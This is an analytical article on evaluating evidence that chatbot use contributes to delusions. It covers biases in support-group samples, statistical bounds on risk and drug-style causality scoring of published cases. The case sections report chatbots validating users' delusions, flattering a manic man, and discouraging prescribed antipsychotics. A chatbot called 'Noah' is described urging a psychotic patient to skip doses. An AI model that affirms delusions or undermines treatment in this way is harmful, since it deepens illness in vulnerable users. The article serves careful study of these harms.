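
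Nobody has published such a repeat survey, and there are too few existing accounts to distinguish between the explanations, which may all be partly right. For now, the cluster is a good reason to ask OpenAI which model version and memory settings each person was using in the month their delusions began, but it is weak evidence that either change made delusions more common.

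## Reading self-selected samples from support groups

The accounts behind the mid-2025 cluster come from people who found a support group or were found by it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the King's College London study of those accounts, reports many percentages, most of which depend on how people reached the group and which questions they answered there.

### How people reached the Human Line Project

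Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, launched the Human Line Project at the end of March 2025, while a relative was in hospital after a breakdown (Patriquin, 2025, *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*). The relative had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson looked on Reddit for similar stories and invited the people who posted them to fill in an online form. He messaged about 25 people in the first week and got about 10 replies, six of which described a death or a hospital admission (Michigan Public, 2026, *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*). We can't use that proportion to estimate how often heavy chatbot use ends in death or hospital admission, because Brisson was looking for breakdowns and people post about them because they were serious.

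Some of the searching also selected for particular beliefs. In *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"*, Harrison Dupré describes a developer in the group who had watched a friend's family fall apart. He searched the web for words that seemed connected to the family's delusions and found hundreds of pages. Anyone the group recruited through such a search would resemble the original case, because the search terms came from it. Members also compared notes on words that kept coming up, such as "recursion" and "spiral", so anyone who joined before filling in the form may have described their illness in the group's vocabulary.

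Other people found the group through the press. A man named James, who believed he was rescuing a conscious ChatGPT, recognised his own experience in a *New York Times* article about Allan Brooks that mentioned the group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used chat logs from 19 volunteers, who similarly came forward through announcements and word of mouth.

### What the King's study did

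The King's researchers analysed forms that people submitted on the project's website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. Brooks sued OpenAI midway through that period. Brisson co-wrote the paper, and Brisson's group removed identifying details before handing over the data.

The researchers started with 137 accounts from users and 100 from other people. They removed non-responses, duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 from users (a 31% drop) and 90 from others (a 10% drop). If people who were still unwell wrote the least detailed accounts, the exclusions removed some of the most severe first-hand cases. Of the 90 second-hand accounts, 40 came from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners.

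Pairs of clinicians read each account and rated every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, settled disagreements. The results count only features rated "present". Delusions were described in 102 accounts (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The delusions were grandiose in 58 accounts and persecutory in 35. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people had been admitted to hospital, 16 of them involuntarily, 31 had lost a job, and four had died by suicide. Only 8 accounts described a recovery.

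The count of 50 cases of validation is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the form for relatives didn't ask what the chatbot wrote and many relatives will never have seen the conversations. The raters coded the chatbot as challenging the user's beliefs in only 3 accounts, but few people would think to mention such a challenge in a complaint about harm.

### How far the raters agreed

Two raters who guessed at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

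κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8% of accounts and kappa was 0.52, which implies that they would have agreed on about 39% by chance. They disagreed on about 54 of the 185 accounts, so the total of 102 depends partly on one man's decisions about those 54. Some of the disagreements were presumably between "present" and "possibly mentioned", which are hard to tell apart when a short account doesn't show how firmly the person held the belief.

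The raters agreed less on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness (kappa 0.35), so the published figure of 44.9% for new illness is among the least reliable in the study. A high percentage of agreement can also mislead. The raters agreed on whether other people were harmed in 93.5% of accounts, but kappa was only 0.27 because nearly all of that agreement was about accounts with no such harm. They always agreed on whether there was a death by suicide.

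### Users and relatives describe different illnesses

The totals combine two groups of people who gave very different answers.

| Coded as present | Users (95) | Relatives, partners and friends (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| First mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
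| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Admitted to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

The researchers think some of these gaps may arise because people with delusions often fail to recognise or report them. They also suggest that relatives may be describing more severe cases, but relatives reported hospitalisation hardly more often than users did, even though they could tick a box for it, which is evidence against that explanation.

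Some of the other gaps come from the form, which had a question about earlier mental illness for users but not for relatives. When a relative wrote nothing about earlier illness, a rater could easily mistake a relapse for a first episode, so the 44.9% is probably too high. In Bergson and colleagues' hospital sample, which was at least backed by medical records, 61% of patients were in their first psychotic episode. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, cited this figure in writing that first-episode patients may be especially vulnerable. But a hospital that sees many first episodes would get a high percentage regardless of chatbot use, so the useful comparison is with its psychotic patients who did not use chatbots.

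Pooling accounts from users and relatives can also create a pattern that neither group reported. The King's paper notes that companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot and calls this consistent with how often people were isolated. But the two findings mostly describe different people, since 30 of the 37 accounts that mention companionship came from users, while 76 of the 105 that mention isolation came from relatives.

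The paper also suggests that chatbots' flattery might explain why grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones. Users reported 19 grandiose and 17 persecutory beliefs, while relatives reported 41 and 23. Relatives may notice claims of a world-changing discovery sooner than private fears. Flattery may still matter, but the evidence for it in these counts comes almost entirely from relatives' reports.

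### What the questions put into the answers

One question for relatives was whether the person had "express[ed] that the AI was conscious, alive, or a real person". Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusional cases, at 46.1%. The question may have been included because Brisson's own relative had held that belief.

The question probably inflated the count, but the belief would probably have ranked first without it. Across all 185 accounts, 41 relatives and 16 users described the belief. If relatives had mentioned it only as often as users, who had no such question, about 15 would have done so, for a total of 31. The next most common theme, religious belief, appeared in 19 accounts. However, the theme is less distinctive of illness than its first place suggests. In the YouGov poll mentioned earlier, 10% to 20% of American adults believed AI systems were already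 conscious, and the users' 16.8% is in the same range. The true figure among these users is probably higher, because people leave things out of a written account that they would affirm in a poll.

Relatives also chose from a list of harms that included psychosis, delusions, anxiety, addiction, arrest, divorce, isolation and the loss of a job, home or child custody. Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, mania and lost sleep were not on the list, so relatives had to think of them unprompted. They mentioned suicidal thoughts in 4 accounts and self-harm in none, but these low counts are weak evidence that the harms were rare. Lost sleep, which clinicians would particularly want to know about, appeared in 12.2% of relatives' accounts and 18.9% of users'.

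The group could easily measure the effect of its own form by randomly showing half of new respondents the checklist and giving the other half an empty box first. If 45 of 100 people shown the checklist described a belief in AI consciousness, and only 20 of 100 given the empty box did, the checklist would have raised the rate by about 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38. Putting the open question first for everyone would also help, because respondents would answer it before the checklist could prompt them.

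### What 185 accounts can support

These accounts are good evidence that a recognisable pattern exists. Dozens of people independently, or almost independently, described hours of conversation, a growing belief supported by the chatbot, and a serious loss. The accounts also show that the harm can affect a range of users, including people with earlier diagnoses and people who reported none, teenagers and the middle-aged, and users of at least seven chatbots. This is enough for clinicians to know what to ask about and for developers to test realistic conversations.

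Support-group accounts cannot show how often chatbot users develop delusions. Dividing 102 delusional cases by 800 million users gives about 1 in 8 million, but those cases come only from people who heard of one support group and wrote to it. The accounts also cannot identify risk factors. Among the 80 that gave a gender, men outnumbered women by 55 to 25, which could mean that men are at higher risk or that a group with its roots on Reddit reached more men. Finally, the accounts cannot show whether a chatbot caused any of these illnesses.

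An analyst who wants to do more than describe the reports has to decide how to handle unequal reporting. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, list three options: taking the reports as they are, assuming a limit on how much reporting differs between groups, or gathering outside information about who reports. The King's study took the first option and presented its results as preliminary. An analyst who takes the second can sometimes draw a modest conclusion about risk from biased reports.

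### A lower limit on relative risk

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) starts from each group's share of the population, which analysts may know even when they do not know how many people were harmed. A group might be men under 30 or the users of one chatbot. If 20% of users belong to a group and 35% of reports concern it, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

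That factor could reflect more harm, more reporting per harm, or both. The report-to-incidence ratio separates them. Call a group's ratio ρ(G) and the ratio for the whole population ρ. Suppose the group's ratio is at most *b* times the average, and the group is over-represented by at least β. Then:

relative risk of the group ≥ β/b

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for everyone, including the group itself.

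The proof takes two steps. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reports per person divided by the average number of reports per person. And reports per person are simply harms per person multiplied by reports per harm. So

over-representation = relative risk × ρ(G)/ρ

If the left side is at least β and the last term is at most *b*, the relative risk is at least β/*b*. With β at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. If *b* were 1.75 or more, the same reports would be compatible with no extra harm.

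The limit *b* has to cover mistaken reports as well as missing ones. Dai, Gradu and colleagues simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, counting a refusal as harm only if the applicant had healthy finances. When every refused applicant complained, the largest *b* for any group was 2.3, because some groups had many refusals of applicants without healthy finances. When applicants in the worst financial shape were the most likely to complain, the largest *b* rose to 2.7. In one of those simulations, a test with β set at 1.6 flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05. Chatbot reports will include people who would have become ill anyway, and if one product attracts more such people, its *b* rises even if everyone is equally willing to report.

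### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator would like to look at them as they come in. Looking repeatedly is a problem for ordinary statistical tests, since with enough looks one of them will cross the threshold by luck. Dai, Gradu and colleagues use a test that works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and wagers that the group is over-represented by more than β. After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by

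1 + λ(x − βμ)

where *x* is 1 if the report concerns the group and 0 if it does not, μ is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and β is 2. The sceptic then claims that the group supplies no more than 20% of reports. At the largest stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group supplies exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler expects no gain. If the group supplies half of the reports, the money grows by about 20% per report.

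In a fair or losing game, the chance that £1 ever grows to £290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the game lasts. An analyst who runs 29 such games, one for each group, therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With the numbers above, the money would reach £290 after about 31 reports. The actual test takes longer because it begins with small stakes and adjusts them as reports come in.

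Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, took each group's share from official vaccination figures, and replayed the reports in the order they arrived. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. A simpler test, which counts each group's reports and adds a margin for luck, needed 69 reports to flag the young men. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

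The researchers already knew which harm to look for, although case reports in early 2021 might have pointed them to it anyway. Even among unvaccinated people, myocarditis is more common in young men, so a flag of this kind shows who is getting ill but not how much of the illness the vaccine caused. Similarly, first episodes of psychosis are most common in young adults, so a test by age would probably flag young users even if chatbots were harmless.

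### ChatGPT and Character.AI

ChatGPT accounts for 68.1% of the King's accounts and Character.AI for 8.1%. Whether either is over-represented depends on its share of users, which nobody publishes on a common basis. In late 2025, OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, Google about 650 million monthly users for Gemini, and Character.AI about 20 million monthly users. If we count only these three and ignore people who use more than one, ChatGPT has 54% of users and Character.AI has 1.4%. Adding Meta's assistant, for which Meta has claimed a billion monthly users, would reduce ChatGPT's share to 32%.

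The table shows the lowest relative risk compatible with the King's accounts for different values of *b*. Any figure of 1 or less means the reports are compatible with no extra risk.

| Assumed *b* | ChatGPT, 54% of users | ChatGPT, 32% of users | Character.AI, 1.4% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal reporting) | 1.25 | 2.10 | 5.96 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 4.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 3.97 |
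| 2 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

With a 54% share, ChatGPT's excess of reports disappears at a *b* of 1.25. Because the average includes ChatGPT's own reports, this requires harms with ChatGPT to be about 1.8 times as likely to be reported as harms with other chatbots, which is easy to believe after a year of news stories about ChatGPT. The excess itself is also doubtful, because many people use several chatbots. If 80% of all chatbot users sometimes use ChatGPT, then its 68.1% of reports is lower than expected.

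Character.AI's excess is harder to dismiss, since reporting would have to be about six times the average to explain it. But the excess rests on only 15 accounts, and the 95% limits for Character.AI's share of reports are about 5% and 13%. At the lower limit, a *b* of 3.7 would explain it. *b* could well be high, because the relatives' form listed Character.AI by name and lawsuits over teenagers had made its risks well known. Its users may also spend more time on it than other people spend on their chatbots. If they spent four times as long, Character.AI would have about 5% of all hours of use, and its excess per hour would be only 1.6 before any correction for reporting. The accounts also cover mental harm of every kind, so the excess might have nothing to do with delusions. A regulator could reasonably treat the 15 accounts as a reason to request Character.AI's own data, but not as a measurement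 of its risk.

The user figures are also global, while 68.6% of the accounts came from North America. A fairly cheap survey would correct this mismatch by asking a random sample of North American adults which chatbots they use and for how long.

### Estimating how unequal reporting is

The remaining unknown is *b*, and experience elsewhere suggests that it can be large. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found that people in some neighbourhoods reported problems such as fallen trees three times as quickly as people in others. Reporting also varies with the harm. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) cites earlier work in which the American vaccine database captured 68% of the polio cases caused by oral polio vaccine and 47% of cases of a bowel obstruction after rotavirus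 vaccine. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, found that the national database of spontaneous reports held only 6.1% of the cases. Delusions during chatbot use are probably more like these kidney injuries, which can have many causes besides a drug, than like polio, which is hard to miss.

Surveying the public would be simple but inefficient. If one user in 1,000 had been harmed and 2% of those had reported it, a survey of 100,000 users would find about 100 people who had been harmed and two who had reported it, far too few to compare products.

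Liu and colleagues had no true count of incidents, so they used duplicate reports to estimate how readily people report. The first report of a fallen tree shows that it fell, and the number of further reports before the city deals with it shows how readily people there report. Duplicate chatbot reports could be used in the same way. If 100 known ChatGPT cases produced 30 further reports in a year and 100 cases with other chatbots produced 15, the reporting rate would be about twice as high for ChatGPT. The weakness is that strangers pass a fallen tree and report it separately, while a delusion may be known only to a sister and a husband who agree which of them will fill in the form.

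A different approach, capture-recapture, compares two incomplete lists of the same kind of case. Biologists use it to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Propensity score weighting for addressing under-reporting in mortality surveillance* gives the usual formula for the total:

N = (M + 1)(n + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here *M* and *n* are the numbers of people on each list, and *m* is the number on both. Suppose a support group had 185 cases, hospitals in the same region had 300, and 5 people were on both lists. The estimate would be about 9,330 cases, and the group would have heard from 2% of them.

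That estimate depends on strict conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* gives six, including that both lists use the same case definition, cover the same place and period, and are independent. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a paper on road-crash injuries, reports that the two conditions that fail most often are independence and every case being equally easy to catch. If psychiatrists told some families about the support group, and the overlap rose from 5 to 11, the estimate would fall by half to about 4,660. The estimate would also be too low because people who never saw a doctor or a support group would be missing from both lists.

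Matching people across lists is also a practical problem. *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, a study from Taiwan, matched vaccine reports to insurance records by national identity number and by dates that agreed to within a week. The King's researchers received no names, so only the Human Line Project, or a trusted intermediary working from its records, could do the matching. The Danish hospital notes described earlier would be a poor list to match against, because only 26 of the 185 accounts came from anywhere in Europe. PsyPost also reports that the Danish team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings of them, which would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini.

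Estimating *b* requires weaker assumptions than estimating the total. Suppose hospitals identified 400 people with delusions linked to ChatGPT and 100 with delusions linked to other chatbots, then asked each family whether anyone had contacted the support group. If 40 families in the ChatGPT group and 5 in the other had contacted it, the reporting rates would be 10% and 5%. Referrals by psychiatrists would raise both rates, but if they raised them by the same factor, the ratio would still be 2. With so few matches, the 95% limits on that ratio would be 0.8 and 4.9. Ten times as many cases would narrow them to about 1.5 and 2.7, which is precise enough to show whether publicity alone could explain ChatGPT's share of reports.

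## Assessing whether the chatbot contributed to a single case

Drug-safety reviewers use causality assessment to judge whether a drug contributed to one person's illness. Even a perfectly corrected count of reports would not show this for a chatbot. Reviewers usually use either the Naranjo scale, a scored questionnaire, or the WHO-UMC system, a set of descriptive categories. *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* calls these the two most widely used methods, but says that nobody has validated them and that no gold standard exists to check them against.

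### The Naranjo scale

A team in Toronto published the Naranjo scale in 1981. An assessor answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "do not know" and adds up the points. "Do not know" always scores 0. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, gives detailed rules for each answer.

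| Question | Yes | No | Chatbot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | The same |
| 2. Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | The same, dated from the start of heavy use |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | The same |
| 4. Did it return on resuming? | +2 | −1 | The same, if the person resumed by choice |
| 5. Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | The same |
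| 6. Did it return on placebo? | −1 | +1 | None |
| 7. Was the blood level toxic? | +1 | 0 | Harmful replies in the chat log |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Hours and intensity of use |
| 9. Did an earlier exposure cause a similar reaction? | +1 | 0 | The same, including other chatbots |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | A clinician's examination |

The questions about timing, stopping, resuming and other causes apply to chatbots almost unchanged, and they account for 7 of the 13 available points. The answer to the question about other causes can change the total by three points. Under LiverTox's rules, an assessor can answer "no" to that question only after a systematic search has excluded other explanations, and a risk factor does not count as a cause. A family history of bipolar disorder would therefore not count as another cause, but a medicine that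 can produce psychosis by itself would.

A blood test shows how much of a drug reached the patient, and assessors can compare that amount with a known toxic level. They can read in a chat log what the chatbot told the user, but no one has established a toxic level of flattery or agreement. Assessors could instead award the point for replies they had listed in advance, such as agreement with a delusion or advice to stop medication, although users who stay well may receive similar replies.

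Hours of chatbot use can stand in for dose, but the illness itself can increase use, a problem that rarely arises with tablets. Mania makes people talk more and sleep less, so an episode that began without the chatbot could still lead to more hours of use. A link between use and symptoms is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed if use changed for an outside reason, such as a week without internet access, and the symptoms then changed too.

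Naranjo's placebo question has no counterpart for chatbots because users can read the replies. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, dropped the question even for drugs because doctors rarely use placebos outside trials. They also pointed out that nobody had justified Naranjo's weights.

The first question has a different weakness, which is that a lenient assessor would award the point for inconclusive reports. Two detailed published reports are enough for a "yes" unless assessors find them inconclusive. Psychiatrists have published more than two about chatbots, but according to *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions. Each new case report would make it easier to award the point, even if all the reports had the same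 flaws.

### The WHO-UMC categories

The WHO-UMC system uses categories instead of points. It comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme. According to the WHO-UMC guide, assessors usually start with "possible" or "probable" and move up or down the categories until they find the one whose criteria fit the case.

A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but another illness or drug could also explain the event. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the person improved in a clinically reasonable way after stopping. It is "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable and something else could plausibly explain the event. Assessors use two other labels, one for cases that need more data and one for cases that nobody can judge.

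"Certain" also requires a specific, recognisable event, such as anaphylaxis immediately after a drug the patient had taken before. The guide excludes all other events from this category, even if they return on rechallenge. Delusions have many causes, so a chatbot case could reach "probable" at most, even if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

The system gives previous reports little weight because its designers wanted it to work for unknown reactions. That suits chatbots better than Naranjo's first question does. But the guide warns that causality assessment cannot prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed. It covers only single cases. For a series of similar cases, UMC's *Clinical assessment* recommends the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965.

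### One answer can change the verdict

Hariri (2026), in *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, scored a case in which the suspected drug was already known to cause psychosis. A 27-year-old soldier was taking cycloserine and several other drugs for tuberculosis. After about three and a half months, he began to hear knocking from the roof and to believe that TikTok could control his emotions. Psychiatrists started the antipsychotic olanzapine and raised the dose over several weeks, and he improved slightly. Other doctors then stopped the cycloserine, and two days later his psychotic symptoms had reportedly gone.

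Hariri gave one point for previous reports, two for timing, one for improvement on stopping and one for objective evidence. She subtracted one because other drugs in the regimen, such as linezolid and moxifloxacin, could have contributed. The total was 4, or "possible". The score would have been "probable" if she had ruled those drugs out (7) or answered "do not know" about other causes (5). The paper's abstract gives the score as 5 and calls it "possible", but the full table adds up to 4, and the scale classes 5 as "probable".

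The point for improvement is doubtful too. The patient's score on a symptom scale fell from 52 to 25, but the 52 came from his first psychiatric assessment, about four weeks before the second rating and before he had taken any olanzapine. Nobody rated him just before the cycloserine was stopped. Hariri acknowledges that the effects of olanzapine and of stopping cycloserine cannot be separated. LiverTox's rules give no point for improvement caused by a nonspecific treatment, which would lower the total to 3. Assessors could therefore defend any total from 3 to 7 for the same patient.

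### Scoring the "You're not crazy" case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, the woman mentioned earlier who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She worked in medicine and had studied language models. She took methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and venlafaxine, an antidepressant. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she used ChatGPT for the first time. During another sleepless night, she pressed it for an AI version of her brother that she felt she was supposed to find, and several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

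Doctors there gave her antipsychotics, stopped the methylphenidate and tapered the venlafaxine. After seven days, she no longer had delusions and went home. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she went back to using ChatGPT heavily. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and spent three days in hospital.

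Pierre and colleagues did not publish a Naranjo score. The table shows two ways of scoring the patient's first episode, with her relapse used as evidence about resuming chatbot use.

| Question | Evidence | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous reports | Several detailed cases, none conclusive | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Timing | Admission followed her first use of ChatGPT | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Stopping | Improved on antipsychotics, without the stimulant | 0 | +1 |
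| 4. Resuming | Relapsed after several simultaneous changes | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Other causes | Sleep loss, stimulant, possible bipolar disorder | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Placebo | None | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Blood level | None | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Dose | No clear test | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Earlier reaction | No earlier chatbot use | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | Hospital staff observed the symptoms | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **2, possible** | **6, probable** |

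Counting the chat log in place of a blood level would add a point to each total. An assessor who thought the belief about her brother had started before she opened ChatGPT would score the timing as −1, which would make the strict total −1, or "doubtful".

The strict total of 2 is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. It reflects plausible timing, symptoms that staff observed and the presence of other causes. A podcast that Ms. A had started that week would also score 2.

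LiverTox recommends scoring each suspected drug separately and treating the one with the highest score as the cause. On the strict reading, methylphenidate scores 3, one point more than ChatGPT, because the drug's link with psychosis is well known. Sleep loss may be the best explanation, but the scale cannot score it as a suspect. Choosing the highest score also works poorly if Ms. A became ill only from the combination of exhaustion, a stimulant and a night spent talking to an encouraging chatbot. Under the WHO-UMC system, her case is "possible" because the other causes could explain it and nobody can tell which change made her better.

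### Two cases of mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event, he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and became convinced that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT told him he might be "a prototype for what's next" and played down the possibility of mania.

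Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. The man gave them a transcript of the conversation, which began after he had taken the drugs. It is unclear whether the conversation began before his first symptoms, so a strict assessor would give 0 for timing. Adding a point for objective evidence and subtracting one for other causes gives a total of 0, or "doubtful".

His refusal of treatment is a separate event with better evidence. In the emergency department he declined olanzapine, citing the chatbot's advice, and the transcript confirms that ChatGPT had discouraged it. But people with mania often refuse medication. He accepted olanzapine when he was admitted, then refused it again during a later hospital stay, after his care plan had restricted chatbot use. The chatbot's contribution to his refusal is therefore "possible", and more plausible than its contribution to the mania.

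Assessors should decide which event they are judging before they score it. *Hyperactive Delirium Temporally Associated With Hydroxyzine in a Child*, a 2026 case report, describes a child who had hallucinations and paranoia before taking the drug. The doctors assessed only the delirium that came later and gave it a Naranjo score of 3. For a chatbot user who was already ill, the event might be a relapse, a missed dose or a dangerous act.

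A Danish case has fewer competing explanations than either Ms. A's or the London man's. The patient, a student in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness and no recent drug use. His smartwatch showed about eight hours of sleep a night. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT, asked it for a psychological assessment and began using it intensively. Over the next few weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. His psychiatrists, who published the case as a preprint in August 2026, agree with him that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT.

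That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, including in people with no family history, and the student was under stress from his thesis and serious illness in his family. He would get two points for timing and one for objective evidence. If assessors considered a first episode of bipolar disorder an alternative cause, his total would be 2, the same as Ms. A's strict score. His total would be 3 if they were unsure and 5, or "probable", if they ruled it out. Years of follow-up could help, because another manic episode without heavy chatbot use would make bipolar disorder the better explanation.

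### Why stopping and resuming rarely settle the question

A dechallenge is most informative when only one thing changes, but admission to a psychiatric hospital changes many things at once. The London man stopped taking recreational drugs, received olanzapine and sleeping pills, and lost access to ChatGPT. He was still improving weeks later without olanzapine, so the medication probably doesn't fully explain his recovery. But he had also stayed off psychedelics and cut down on chatbots, so his recovery doesn't show which of the two was the cause.

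The Danish student came closer to recovering without treatment. He received one injection of a sedative and never took the olanzapine that doctors prescribed at discharge. His symptoms seemed to fade on the ward while he kept talking to ChatGPT, but he later said he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out. His apparent improvement therefore doesn't count against the chatbot as a cause. He was free of delusions three weeks after discharge, but the published account does not say whether or when he stopped using ChatGPT heavily.

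A cleaner test would come from someone who stopped using a chatbot on a known date while living at home, with no change in medicines, drugs or sleep, and whose symptoms a clinician had rated before and after. Doctors should not delay treatment to create such a case, but they could record one when it happens. Even then, improvement would not prove that the chatbot had contributed, because some episodes would have ended anyway. Suppose 60% of people improve within two weeks of stopping if the chatbot was sustaining their delusions, and 30% improve in that time if it was not. Improvement would then double the odds that the chatbot was involved, which would raise an assessor's estimate from 20% to 33%.

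Deliberate rechallenge would be unethical because it would mean asking someone who had recovered from psychosis to resume the conversations that might have caused it, at the risk of another admission or a suicide attempt. According to the WHO-UMC guide, rechallenge is rarely justified even for drugs.

However, patients do resume chatbot use by themselves. Ms. A's relapse is hard to count as a positive rechallenge because she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted methylphenidate and venlafaxine, and lost sleep. ChatGPT had also changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". LiverTox's rules require a similar dose by the same route, and a different model hardly meets that standard. Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they take as support for the view that the chatbot's role was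 coincidental. An assessor who awarded two points for the relapse would be treating the same episode as evidence that the chatbot contributed.

If a patient resumed the same kind of use and stayed well, that would be evidence that the chatbot had not contributed to the original harm. Naranjo's scale subtracts a point for this, but doctors have little reason to publish a case in which the harm did not recur.

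### Time order and the chat log

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the possibility of reverse causation, in which emerging psychosis or loneliness leads people to seek AI companionship. If relatives notice the delusion only after the chatbot use began, the recorded order of events is the same as if the chatbot had caused it.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case with records early enough to show whether the psychosis or the chatbot use came first. Doctors had already diagnosed a 19-year-old man with psychosis and prescribed medication when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah". If he had first seen a psychiatrist two months later, the chatbot use might have seemed to come before the psychosis. The chatbot could still have made him worse, because it agreed that "all chemicals are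 poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He improved over about three months, but he also switched to injected medication and cut down on the chatbot in that period.

The Naranjo scale's two points for timing therefore give this evidence too much weight. Suppose the recorded delusion follows heavy use in every case that a chatbot causes, and in 80% of the cases in which early illness leads to heavy use. Finding that the delusion followed heavy use would then multiply the odds that the chatbot, rather than early illness, was the cause by only 1/0.8, or 1.25.

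A dated chat log can help rule out some explanations, because it may show whether the user already held the belief when the chatbot first endorsed it.

| Order in the log | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| The user states a firm belief, then the chatbot agrees | The chatbot did not start the belief but may have strengthened it |
| The user raises an idea tentatively, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain | The chatbot may have helped turn an idea into a delusion |
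| The chatbot raises the idea and the user adopts it | The chatbot may have supplied the content of the delusion |
| The chatbot disagrees and the user becomes more certain anyway | The illness was probably progressing without its support |

Ms. A's log fits the second row best. She raised the idea about her brother herself and told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT first warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It then described "digital resurrection tools" and, as she grew more convinced, reassured her that she was not crazy. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped the delusions form. This is a reasonable reading of how the belief developed, but the log cannot show what she would have believed after another sleepless night without ChatGPT. She also arrived at hospital with pressured speech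 and racing ideas, which are harder to attribute to a chatbot's agreement.

Message times in the chat log also put an upper limit on how long the user could have slept. The log preserves what was said and when, even if the patient's memory changes after reading about similar cases. The Danish student contacted a journalist about ChatGPT's role roughly six months after he left hospital, when he had read a newspaper article about AI and delusions, and his memory could have changed by then. His psychiatrists saw how grandiose his beliefs had been only when they read the log, which led them to settle on a diagnosis of mania.

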